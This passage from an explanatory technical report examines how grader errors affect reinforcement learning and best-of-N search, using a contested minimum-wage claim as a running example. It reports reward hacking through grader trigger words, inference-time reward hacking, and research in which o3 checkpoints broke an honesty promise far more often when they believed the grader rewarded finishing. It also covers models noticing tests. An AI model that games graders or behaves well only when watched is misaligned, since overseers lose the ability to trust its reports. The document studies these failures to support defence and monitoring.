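A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a J of 0. If J is negative, the grader accepts false answers more often than true ones. The standard error of the estimate is

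$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_{\text{true}}}+\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_{\text{false}}}}\approx0.035$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.78.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) estimated these rates for several reward models on a fifth of their data. They first altered half of the correct answers to get equal numbers of right and wrong ones. One mathematics reward model accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the right ones. Altered answers can make a grader look better than it is, so the designer should also label some of the policy's real answers.

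Contested statements have no trusted labels, so the grader has to be tested on substitutes. The closest are statements that experts disputed until new evidence settled them, and sound research summaries to which someone has deliberately added an error. The grader's error rates on these may differ from its error rates on statements still in dispute.

### Why the learning signal scales with J

Suppose a share $a$ of the policy's answers to a prompt are right. The average reward is then $a\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$. Subtracting it from the average reward for right answers and for wrong answers gives their advantages:

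$$A_{\text{right}}=\mathrm{TPR}-\text{average}=(1-a)J \qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\mathrm{FPR}-\text{average}=-aJ$$

The gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers equals J. If half the answers are right, a perfect grader gives right answers an advantage of +0.5 and wrong answers −0.5, while the grader in the example gives them +0.355 and −0.355 on average. If J is zero, right and wrong answers get the same average advantage, and if J is negative, wrong answers get the higher one.

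Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the gap but not its sign.

### Learning, drift and decline

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when these updates continue for a long time. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, their simplest equation is

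$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When J is above zero, $p$ falls towards zero, and when J is below zero, $p$ rises towards 1. When J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. A weaker grader with a positive J slows learning but leads to the same end point, which is why Rad and colleagues describe noise as affecting the "rate" and not the "fate" of training.

The equation assumes that the reward is 0 or 1 and that the chance of a grading error depends only on whether the answer is right. It also assumes that the policy's accuracy on each prompt changes independently of the others, that updates are small, and that groups are large enough for random variation to average out. The policy must sometimes answer correctly, or training has no right answers to reinforce.

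The basic result also assumes no KL penalty. With one, $p$ settles between the extremes. If J is positive, it settles below the original model's error rate but above zero, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that grading errors make the final accuracy strictly worse. A longer run therefore can't fully make up for a poor grader when there is a KL penalty.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on programming problems, where they could check solutions by running tests and then flip some verdicts at random. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, with no KL penalty and five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 test problems on the first attempt.

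| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results support the boundary at zero, but the runs were too short to show whether noisy and clean training reach the same final accuracy. A software setting that gave no reward to answers over the length limit may also have contributed to the collapse at −0.1 by lowering J further.

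At a J of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more damage than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but that part of their theory predicts better results from the lenient grader, which never rejects a right program, and that grader did worse. The difference is better explained by the start of training, when 12.8% of programs are right. The gap in advantage between right and wrong programs, $J/\sigma$, is then about 1.56 for the strict grader, which never accepts a wrong program, and 0.68 for the lenient one, so the model should learn faster from the strict grader at first.

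### An average can hide a harmful class

In the invented sample of 400 statements, a tenth of the true statements and a tenth of the false ones are contested, and the sample looks different once the designer separates these from the rest.

| Statements | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 171 of 180 (95%) | 27 of 180 (15%) | 0.80 |
| Contested | 11 of 20 (55%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | −0.10 |
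| All | 182 of 200 (91%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.71 |

The same theory predicts that training will make the model worse on the contested statements, even though the overall J of 0.71 suggests that training will work well. GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so good grading of the wage rate does not correct the reward on the employment statement. With these rates, the overall J would stay positive until contested statements made up 89% of the sample.

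The test results could also hide the damage. If contested statements made up 10% of the test, and accuracy fell from 60% to 50% on them but rose from 60% to 80% on the rest, overall accuracy would still rise from 60% to 77%.

The predicted decline assumes that each prompt evolves separately. In a real model, all prompts share the same parameters, so better reasoning on ordinary statements might carry over to contested ones and offset the decline. The estimate of J is also very uncertain. With 20 true and 20 false contested statements, its 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to +0.20. The designer would need about 180 of each to distinguish a J of −0.10 from zero, so contested statements have to be sampled deliberately.

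### Random errors and errors the policy can exploit

Two graders can have the same J and very different effects on training. Suppose both accept 55% of true contested answers and 65% of false ones. The first errs at random, so a false answer that passes once may fail the next time. The second always gives the same verdict on the same answer. On 100 disputed questions, it accepts only the true answer to 35, only the false answer to 45, and both answers to 20. If training on one question didn't affect the others, the first grader would slowly push the policy towards false answers on all 100 questions. The second would make the policy nearly certain of the true answer on 35 questions and of the false answer on 45.

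In their October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Systematic errors are the only kind a policy can learn to cause, which it does by producing that property.

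Two experiments in the survey show how much the effects of grader errors on training can differ. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions. Its accuracy on a mathematics test still reached 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a grader that could be tricked with the word "python" into accepting wrong answers. The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a grader without this flaw.

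Measuring J before training can miss this second kind of error. If 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain the trigger and the grader is otherwise perfect, J starts at 0.99. But every answer containing the trigger earns full reward, so the policy learns to use it more often. Once every answer contains it, the grader accepts everything and J is zero.

Whether a policy finds a trigger depends on how often the policy already produces it and how much extra reward the trigger brings. In the arithmetic experiments, accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the trigger was opening with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this stall, because it brought too little extra reward.

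For the employment statement, the trigger could be the conclusion itself. If the grader scores answers higher when they say employment falls, the policy can receive extra reward from the first training step, because it probably gives that conclusion often already. It doesn't have to learn to produce an odd keyword first.

### Results that don't fit the simple theory

In the 40% experiment, Lv and colleagues flipped the reward for whole questions, so the grader had a J of −1 on those questions and +1 on the rest. The model still improved on new problems. A likely reason is that the errors partly cancelled, as Wilson and colleagues found for wrong majority votes. A judge's errors on disputed economics may cancel much less if most of them favour the same side.

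Grading errors did more harm to other models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, although the average J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning when J is above zero. Another study in the survey found that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62.

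Training can also seem to work when the reward contains no information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest of the text for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers suggest the cause is how GRPO caps its updates or the model's existing strength, and the question is still open.

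A designer should therefore treat a clearly positive J as a minimum requirement, not as a forecast of success. A run with random rewards is a useful comparison, because an improvement that also appears there can't be credited to the grader. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

### What leaky tests did to training

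The experiments above mostly used errors that researchers had added on purpose. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors the grader already had, and registered the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The grader was the tests from a widely used set of programming problems, about three per problem. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time, but a second set of about 105 tests per problem catches many of them.

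Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with five runs each. The sets differed only in which tests supplied the reward. On new problems, the models trained with the stricter tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with 95% confidence that the gap was below 0.75 points. But the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points.

An audit found that about 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests were truly wrong, and that the others failed because of problems with the tests. But the share of false positives was already at its long-run level in the first few training steps. The untrained model made the same mistakes, and the wrong programs shared no trick that the policy could learn.

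The result held in two more families of small models, though it may not hold for larger models or longer runs. It supports the distinction between persistent errors and exploitable ones, since persistence alone did little harm. It is less reassuring about a judge that prefers one conclusion on the minimum wage, because that conclusion is simple for the model being trained to repeat.

Zhang also found a way to predict, with little compute, which problems would produce false rewards. Before training, the original model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. The ranking of problems by this count closely matched their ranking by false rewards during training, with a correlation of 0.80. A designer could do the same for minimum wage prompts by having economists check answers that a cheap judge accepts, then repairing or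 removing the prompts where the judge made the most errors.

### Correcting for known errors

If a designer knows the grader's error rates, a simple formula can remove their average effect. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

For the ordinary statements in the invented example, an accepted answer then receives a reward of about 1.06 and a rejected one about −0.19. True answers average $0.95\times1.0625-0.05\times0.1875=1$ and false ones average 0, as they would with a perfect grader.

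Standard GRPO cancels this correction, because its normalization undoes any shift or positive scaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip the division by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of the error-free standard deviation. With the first version, accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points on grade-school mathematics, depending on the model and the grader, and by 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming.

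Those gains may not come entirely from correcting the grader's errors. The experiments used one pair of error rates for every prompt, so when the division was left out, the correction multiplied all the advantages by the same number. This is equivalent to giving the reward more weight against the KL penalty. In one test with artificial errors, a corrected run reached 71.04%, while training on perfect rewards reached 65.69%. Removing errors can't explain that difference. A designer might get some of the same benefit by adjusting the KL penalty.

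The correction also assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant that needs only the share of correct answers that the grader rejects. It failed on wrong labels copied from the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the exact error rates. Nobody has tested either version against an error that the policy can learn to trigger.

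The formula could train the policy away from the truth on contested statements. With an estimated J of −0.10, an accepted answer gets a reward of −3.5 and a rejected one gets +6.5, so the policy learns to write answers the grader rejects. This is the wrong direction if the true J is +0.10, which the small sample can't rule out. It is safer to remove those prompts or send them to a grader that can judge some part of the answer.

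Occasional access to a trusted grader has limited benefit. In the arithmetic experiments, using one on every tenth step let stalled policies improve again, but later than with a clean grader. Preventing a collapse required a trusted grader on every second step, and the policy still kept producing the trigger.

### Monitoring a run when truth can't be checked

In the rubric experiments, a stronger reference grader's scores fell while the training grader's rose, which revealed a problem. A designer can run the same check on contested statements with a stronger model or a group of experts. But if both scores rise, the policy may be fooling both graders. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning models also learned to fool the stronger reference judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

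Some questions mixed in with the contested ones are settled, such as what a particular study found about teenage employment, and these provide a more independent signal. The designer should keep some of them out of training and use them to re-estimate TPR and FPR as the policy changes, because a grader's errors can grow as the answers get better. In an experiment outside reinforcement learning, the share of wrong answers that a grader caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger.

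The rewording test from the mathematics experiments needs no labels. The designer should also run it on answers from before training, because only a drop in score that grows during training is evidence of something the policy has learned. A small drop doesn't show that the claims are true, because rewording leaves a biased conclusion in place.

The designer should also report results separately for each class of statement, such as wage rates, findings of named studies, forecasts, disputed causes and questions of value, because averages can hide large losses. This happens even in mathematics. In one study of majority-vote training, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve another 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. On disputed causes, where nobody can measure accuracy, the designer can report how often the policy takes each side. A large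 shift during training, with no new evidence to justify it, suggests that the grader is determining which side the policy takes.

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for researchers. They recommend naming the grader's version and settings and giving its error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, with false positives and false negatives reported separately. Researchers should also test model judges with adversarial answers and show a trusted score next to the training reward. Gupta and Joshi further recommend several runs, more than one model family, comparisons with random rewards, tests newer than the model, and results for both the best and the final saved versions of the model. For contested statements, a designer should also report who supplied the trusted labels and how statements were classed as contested.

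### When a model learns what the grader wants

All of these checks assume that good behaviour on the monitored items predicts behaviour on the rest. That assumption fails if the policy has learned to work out what a grader wants and act on it, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. One of the researchers explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) how this differs from reward hacking. A model that avoids cheating only because it expects the grader to notice is reward-seeking without hacking, and it has no reason to avoid cheating when it is unsupervised.

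Such a model behaves identically to one that simply wants to do the task, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize that it was being tested.

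They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

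Across 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's supposed style preferences also tended to grow during training, though the trend varied between tests. OpenAI included a fictional EU law about coding style as a control, and results changed relatively little in comparisons that didn't involve the grader. In a separate experiment, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to exploit its rewards shifted by 86.

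These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes graders want, but they don't establish that it always does. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Differences in the models or their training could explain the conflict, but nobody has yet isolated the cause.

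According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, about three more weeks of the same kind of training roughly doubled how often a version of Olmo said it was being tested. Noticing a test is different from trying to please the grader, but it could still make a monitored sample look better than ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework may help explain why models differ.

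A designer could adapt the contrastive test to the employment statement without knowing whether it is true. One copy of the trained model would learn from documents that the grader gives higher scores to answers that find job losses, and the other would learn that it gives higher scores to answers that find none. The documents would contain no evidence about employment. If the two copies then reached different conclusions from the same studies, their answers would depend at least partly on what they had learned about the grader.

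## How reward errors limit search

A policy can exploit a grader's errors even without further training. Search generates many candidate answers to a question and keeps the one the grader selects. More search keeps helping if the grader's check is exact, but with an imperfect check the improvement eventually stops, and more search sometimes makes the final answer worse.

### Three ways to search

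Repeated sampling, in which the policy keeps answering until the grader accepts an answer, suits graders that return pass or fail, while best-of-N suits graders that return a score. Tree search works on unfinished answers. It generates several next steps, estimates how promising each is and extends the best, so it can abandon a poor line of argument early.

Search can also supply training data. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games, used tree search to choose its moves. It was then trained to predict the moves the search favored and the winner of each game, which made the next round of search stronger. Developers of language models use a simpler version when they sample many answers, keep the ones the grader accepts and train the model on those. Any answers the grader wrongly accepts become training data too.

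### When the check is exact

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved how many operations it takes to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The usual algorithm needs about n log n operations for n samples. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the minimum in the standard theoretical model is about n times the square root of log n. OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. An outside blogger rebuilt the Lean proof in about four hours and found no unfinished steps. The checker also rejected a deliberately altered version of the theorem.

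A proof that passes Lean's check is as trustworthy on the millionth attempt as on the first, so more attempts can only raise the chance of finding a correct proof. A specialist still has to read results that haven't been checked this way. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers by an unreleased OpenAI model and repeats the company's warning that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

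Lean checks only the theorem as written. To state the employment claim in Lean, someone would have to include the disputed assumptions, such as which places are fair to compare. A proof would then show only that the claim follows from those assumptions.

### The acceptance ceiling

Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and the grader has a true-positive rate of $T$ and a false-positive rate of $F$. On each attempt, the grader accepts a correct answer with probability $pT$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-p)F$. Otherwise it rejects the answer, and the policy tries again with the same odds. Rejections therefore delay the result without changing its chance of being right, which is

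$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}$$

If $p$ is 0.3, $T$ is 0.9 and $F$ is 0.2, the accuracy is 0.27/0.41, or about 66%. With $F$ at 0.05, it is about 89%. Allowing more attempts does not raise either figure. In the first case, the policy needs 2.4 attempts on average to get an accepted answer, and the chance of getting none in ten attempts is only 0.5%.

Reducing false acceptances usually helps more than reducing false rejections. Raising $T$ from 0.9 to 1 would increase the 66% to 68%, while halving $F$ would increase it to 79%. False acceptances matter most on very hard questions. If the policy is right once in a million attempts, and the grader accepts every correct answer and only 0.1% of wrong ones, about 99.9% of the accepted answers will still be wrong.

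The formula also shows that acceptance multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $T/F$, so sampling until the grader accepts helps only if $T$ is larger than $F$, that is, if Youden's index is positive. The invented grader accepted 55% of true contested statements and 65% of false ones, so selecting answers with it would lower a policy's accuracy from 50% to 46%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, identified this ceiling and measured it on programming problems. They graded programs with a short set of tests and used a much longer set to check which accepted programs worked. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

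When problems differ in difficulty, programs accepted after many rejections are especially unreliable. In a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues treat 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The grader accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula, accuracy can be at most 96% on easy problems and 37% on hard ones. Among programs accepted on the first attempt, 84% are correct. After many rejections, nearly all the remaining problems are hard, so the share of accepted programs that are correct falls towards 37%.

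If using a wrong program is very harmful, it is better to give up early. In the experiments, when the loss from a wrong program was four times the gain from a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of four models. These experiments covered only short programs, and the grader never rejected a correct one.

Later work found a better way to allocate attempts across problems, though it does not raise the ceiling on any one problem. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, compared two ways of working through a large set of problems. The first is to keep attempting each problem until an answer passes the grader, and the second is to try every problem once before returning to the failures. They prove that the second method solves more problems with the same number of attempts, even with an imperfect grader, provided that $T$ is larger than $F$. On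 grade-school mathematics, the second method solved 81% of the problems, while the first solved 34% with the same number of attempts. They exclude purely subjective tasks, which have no correct answer.

Training on accepted answers raises $p$, and it can also raise the ceiling if the grader's errors are random. In the first example, each round then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.5, so accuracy rises from 30% to 66%, 90% and 98%. But if the grader always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it will accept again every wrong answer left after the first round, so accuracy stays at 66% however many rounds follow.

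### Why best-of-N can get worse

Another problem with best-of-N is that the highest-scoring answer may be badly overrated rather than good. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose 29% of a policy's answers are correct and score 7, 70% are wrong and score 3, and 1% are misleading and score 10. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if the sample includes at least one correct answer and no misleading ones, which happens with probability $0.99^N-0.70^N$.

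| Answers sampled | 1 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chosen answer is correct | 29% | 72% | 88% | 37% | 0.004% |

If the designer instead used a pass mark of 5 and kept the first answer to pass, accuracy would stay at 29/30, or about 97%, for any large budget. The same grader can therefore be a reliable filter even when it is useless for picking the best answer from a large sample.

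Accuracy collapses here because the grader's worst errors are in its highest scores. Other kinds of error do less harm. If each score is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, half of the top-scoring answer's lead over the average answer comes from better quality. More sampling then keeps improving quality, though more slowly than the scores rise.

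The KL divergence from the policy's ordinary answers measures how strong this selection is. If $u$ is an answer's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, the best of $N$ has probability density $Nu^{N-1}$. When no scores tie, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The result is 0.64 for 4 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

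Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the best-known early study of the problem. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimized harder against a small model, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N, they described the large model's score with the curve

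$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 answers.

Theory caught up in 2025. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can do as well as any method under demanding conditions if $N$ is well chosen, but gets worse once $N$ is too large. They also prove a limit that applies to every method of selection. In the worst case, the chosen answer falls short of the ideal by at least

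$$\frac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the grader's typical error on the policy's ordinary answers, and $C$ measures how rarely the policy writes the kind of answer the designer wants. If 1% of its answers are of that kind, $C$ is 100. A typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 can then cost a quarter of the scale. A small average error is therefore little comfort when the good answers are rare.

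Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under common assumptions, true quality changes direction at most once as $N$ grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, and a designer has to find out which case applies. The theorem therefore allows steady improvement, although their paper describes reward hacking as inevitable.

### Choosing N by calibration

HedgeTune, an algorithm from the same paper, looks for the turning point. It needs a sample of answers that have both a grader's score and a trusted score. It ranks the answers by the grader's score, estimates the trusted score at each rank, and uses the density $Nu^{N-1}$ to calculate the expected trusted score of the answer the grader ranks highest out of $N$. For the invented grader above, this gives $N = 10$.

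The algorithm can also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which favours high-scoring answers without always picking the highest. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the grader disagree with the trusted score only on the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Once there were about 50 answers to choose from, the tuned version earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

No trusted score exists for whether an answer reaches the right conclusion about employment. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger model as the judge, but this would only find the $N$ whose answers that judge scores highest. Labour economists could provide trusted scores for something narrower, such as how accurately an answer reports the studies it cites.

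The designer would have to score many answers, because the errors that matter are rare. In the invented example, a calibration sample of 100 answers would contain no misleading answer 37% of the time. In those cases, the algorithm would find no turning point, and the designer would conclude that more sampling always helps.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A reward model is most likely to be badly wrong about answers unlike those it usually sees. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) therefore lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on the policy's ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward.

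They trained this network only on grade-school mathematics, then tested it on three sets of questions. The table shows accuracy when choosing from 512 answers, and the brackets show the best accuracy at any sample size.

| How the answer was chosen | Grade-school mathematics | Harder mathematics | Varied reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
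| Highest reward after the penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Most familiar answer, ignoring the reward | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on grade-school mathematics. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked better. Having a reward model can evidently be worse than having none when a designer searches hard against it on unfamiliar questions.

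This method needs only prompts, because the policy generates the answers, so the data already exist for contested statements. But someone still has to choose the size of the penalty, and the obvious way is to compare the policy's answers with known correct ones. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy with 512 answers ranged from 72.5% with a weak penalty to 81.0% with a strong one.

Familiar answers can also be wrong. On the employment statement, the penalty would favour whichever argument the policy makes most often, even when that argument is mistaken, and would reduce the credit for an unusual but correct reading of the evidence.

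Huang and colleagues instead limit how far selection can move the answers away from the original model's. Their method accepts each answer with a probability that rises with its score, but limits how much a high score can help. They prove that, beyond a certain point, more sampling can't make the result worse. The method needs no labels to run, but the right limit depends on the size of the grader's errors, which nobody can measure on the disputed conclusion itself.

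### Filtering before ranking

An earlier section recommended checking facts first and counting approval only for answers that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) tested a similar arrangement for safety and found a weakness. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each of 714 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. A safety filter removed some answers, and a reward model chose the highest-scoring of the rest. A separate classifier then judged whether the chosen answer was unsafe.

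With one reward model, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with a single answer to 13.4% with 256. When a different reward model ranked the same answers, the share fell to 6.8%. The filter was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the ranking. With 256 answers, only 1.6% of choices were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter. In the other unsafe cases, an unsafe answer outscored every safe one.

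The risk therefore depends on more than the filter's error rate. Wachi and colleagues prove that if the unsafe answers that pass the filter are more likely than safe ones to get extremely high scores, an unsafe choice becomes almost certain as $N$ grows, even if the filter makes very few mistakes. Limiting the influence of high scores reduces the danger in such cases, but it can't remove unsafe answers that have already passed. With the second reward model, the limit made the result slightly worse, at 8.7% unsafe.

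If a fact-checker misses a popular falsehood, an approval score would rank it highly. A designer can test for this by planting errors in accurate summaries of studies and checking whether the altered summaries that pass also tend to get higher approval scores. If they do, it would be safer to choose at random among the answers that pass, which doesn't remove the errors the fact-checker missed but avoids favouring them.

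### Tree search with learned values

The theory of Wachi and colleagues does not cover tree search, but the KL formula suggests that the danger there is greater. Suppose a search builds an answer in ten steps and keeps the best of ten continuations at each one. It grades only 100 candidates, but the KL divergence can reach

$$10\left(\ln 10-\frac{9}{10}\right)\approx 14$$

Choosing the best of 100 complete answers gives a KL divergence of only 3.6 nats from the model's original distribution. Reaching 14 nats, as search can when the grader guides every step, would take more than three million complete answers. An error in the grader can therefore affect the result much more when it guides every step.

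*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) lists tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. The researchers divided answers into steps and used a learned value model to estimate which partial answers were promising. Text allows far more continuations than a board game, so they limited how far the search could extend each branch, and it tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. It was also hard to train a value model accurate enough to guide every step. Search could still improve a finished model's answers, but the researchers couldn't reproduce AlphaGo's cycle of repeated improvement.

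AlphaProof, whose details Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in November 2025, is the clearest success since then. It uses learned values to guide a tree search for mathematical proofs, but an exact check in Lean determines whether a proof is valid. A bad estimate may waste time or cause the search to miss a proof, but it can't make an invalid proof count as a success, so the search results can safely be used to train the next version of the system.

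For the employment statement, a value model would have to predict whether a half-finished argument will lead to the truth. It could learn only from the final grader's scores, because no finished argument is labeled with the true answer. The search would then find the opening steps most likely to lead to an answer the grader scores highly.

### A thousand answers about employment

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers about whether a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces employment. Half say it does and half say it doesn't. An approval model gives the second group 0.41 more reward on average, the gap a 60–40 vote would produce. Within each group, differences in wording give the scores a standard deviation of 1.

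If the designer compares one random answer from each group, the answer reporting no reduction wins 61% of the time. If the designer takes the best of all 1,000 answers, the winner reports no reduction about 79% of the time. The winner scores about 3.5 points above the average answer in the other group, and its conclusion accounts for at most 0.41 of those points. The rest comes from wording, so the search mainly selects for phrasing that raters find persuasive, such as a confident tone or citations they are unlikely to open, and secondarily for the more popular conclusion.

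A source-based score would instead favour accurate reporting, but also cautious claims that are easy to look up. Suppose each answer makes ten claims, and each claim independently has an 80% chance of being marked as supported. About 107 of the 1,000 answers would then get full marks. If the checker treats both sides equally, about half of those would reach each conclusion, just as before the search.

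If 3% of the claims marked as supported are unsupported, about 26% of the answers with perfect scores contain at least one such claim. Sampling a million answers instead of a thousand would not change that share. Using approval to break ties between perfect-scoring answers would again select for persuasive wording, so the designer should choose among them at random or add another check, such as whether the answer covers the main studies on both sides.

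There is also little reason to sample so many, because with these figures 40 answers would include at least one with full marks 99% of the time. A larger sample is worthwhile only if few answers pass the extra check and economists have confirmed that those that do are better.
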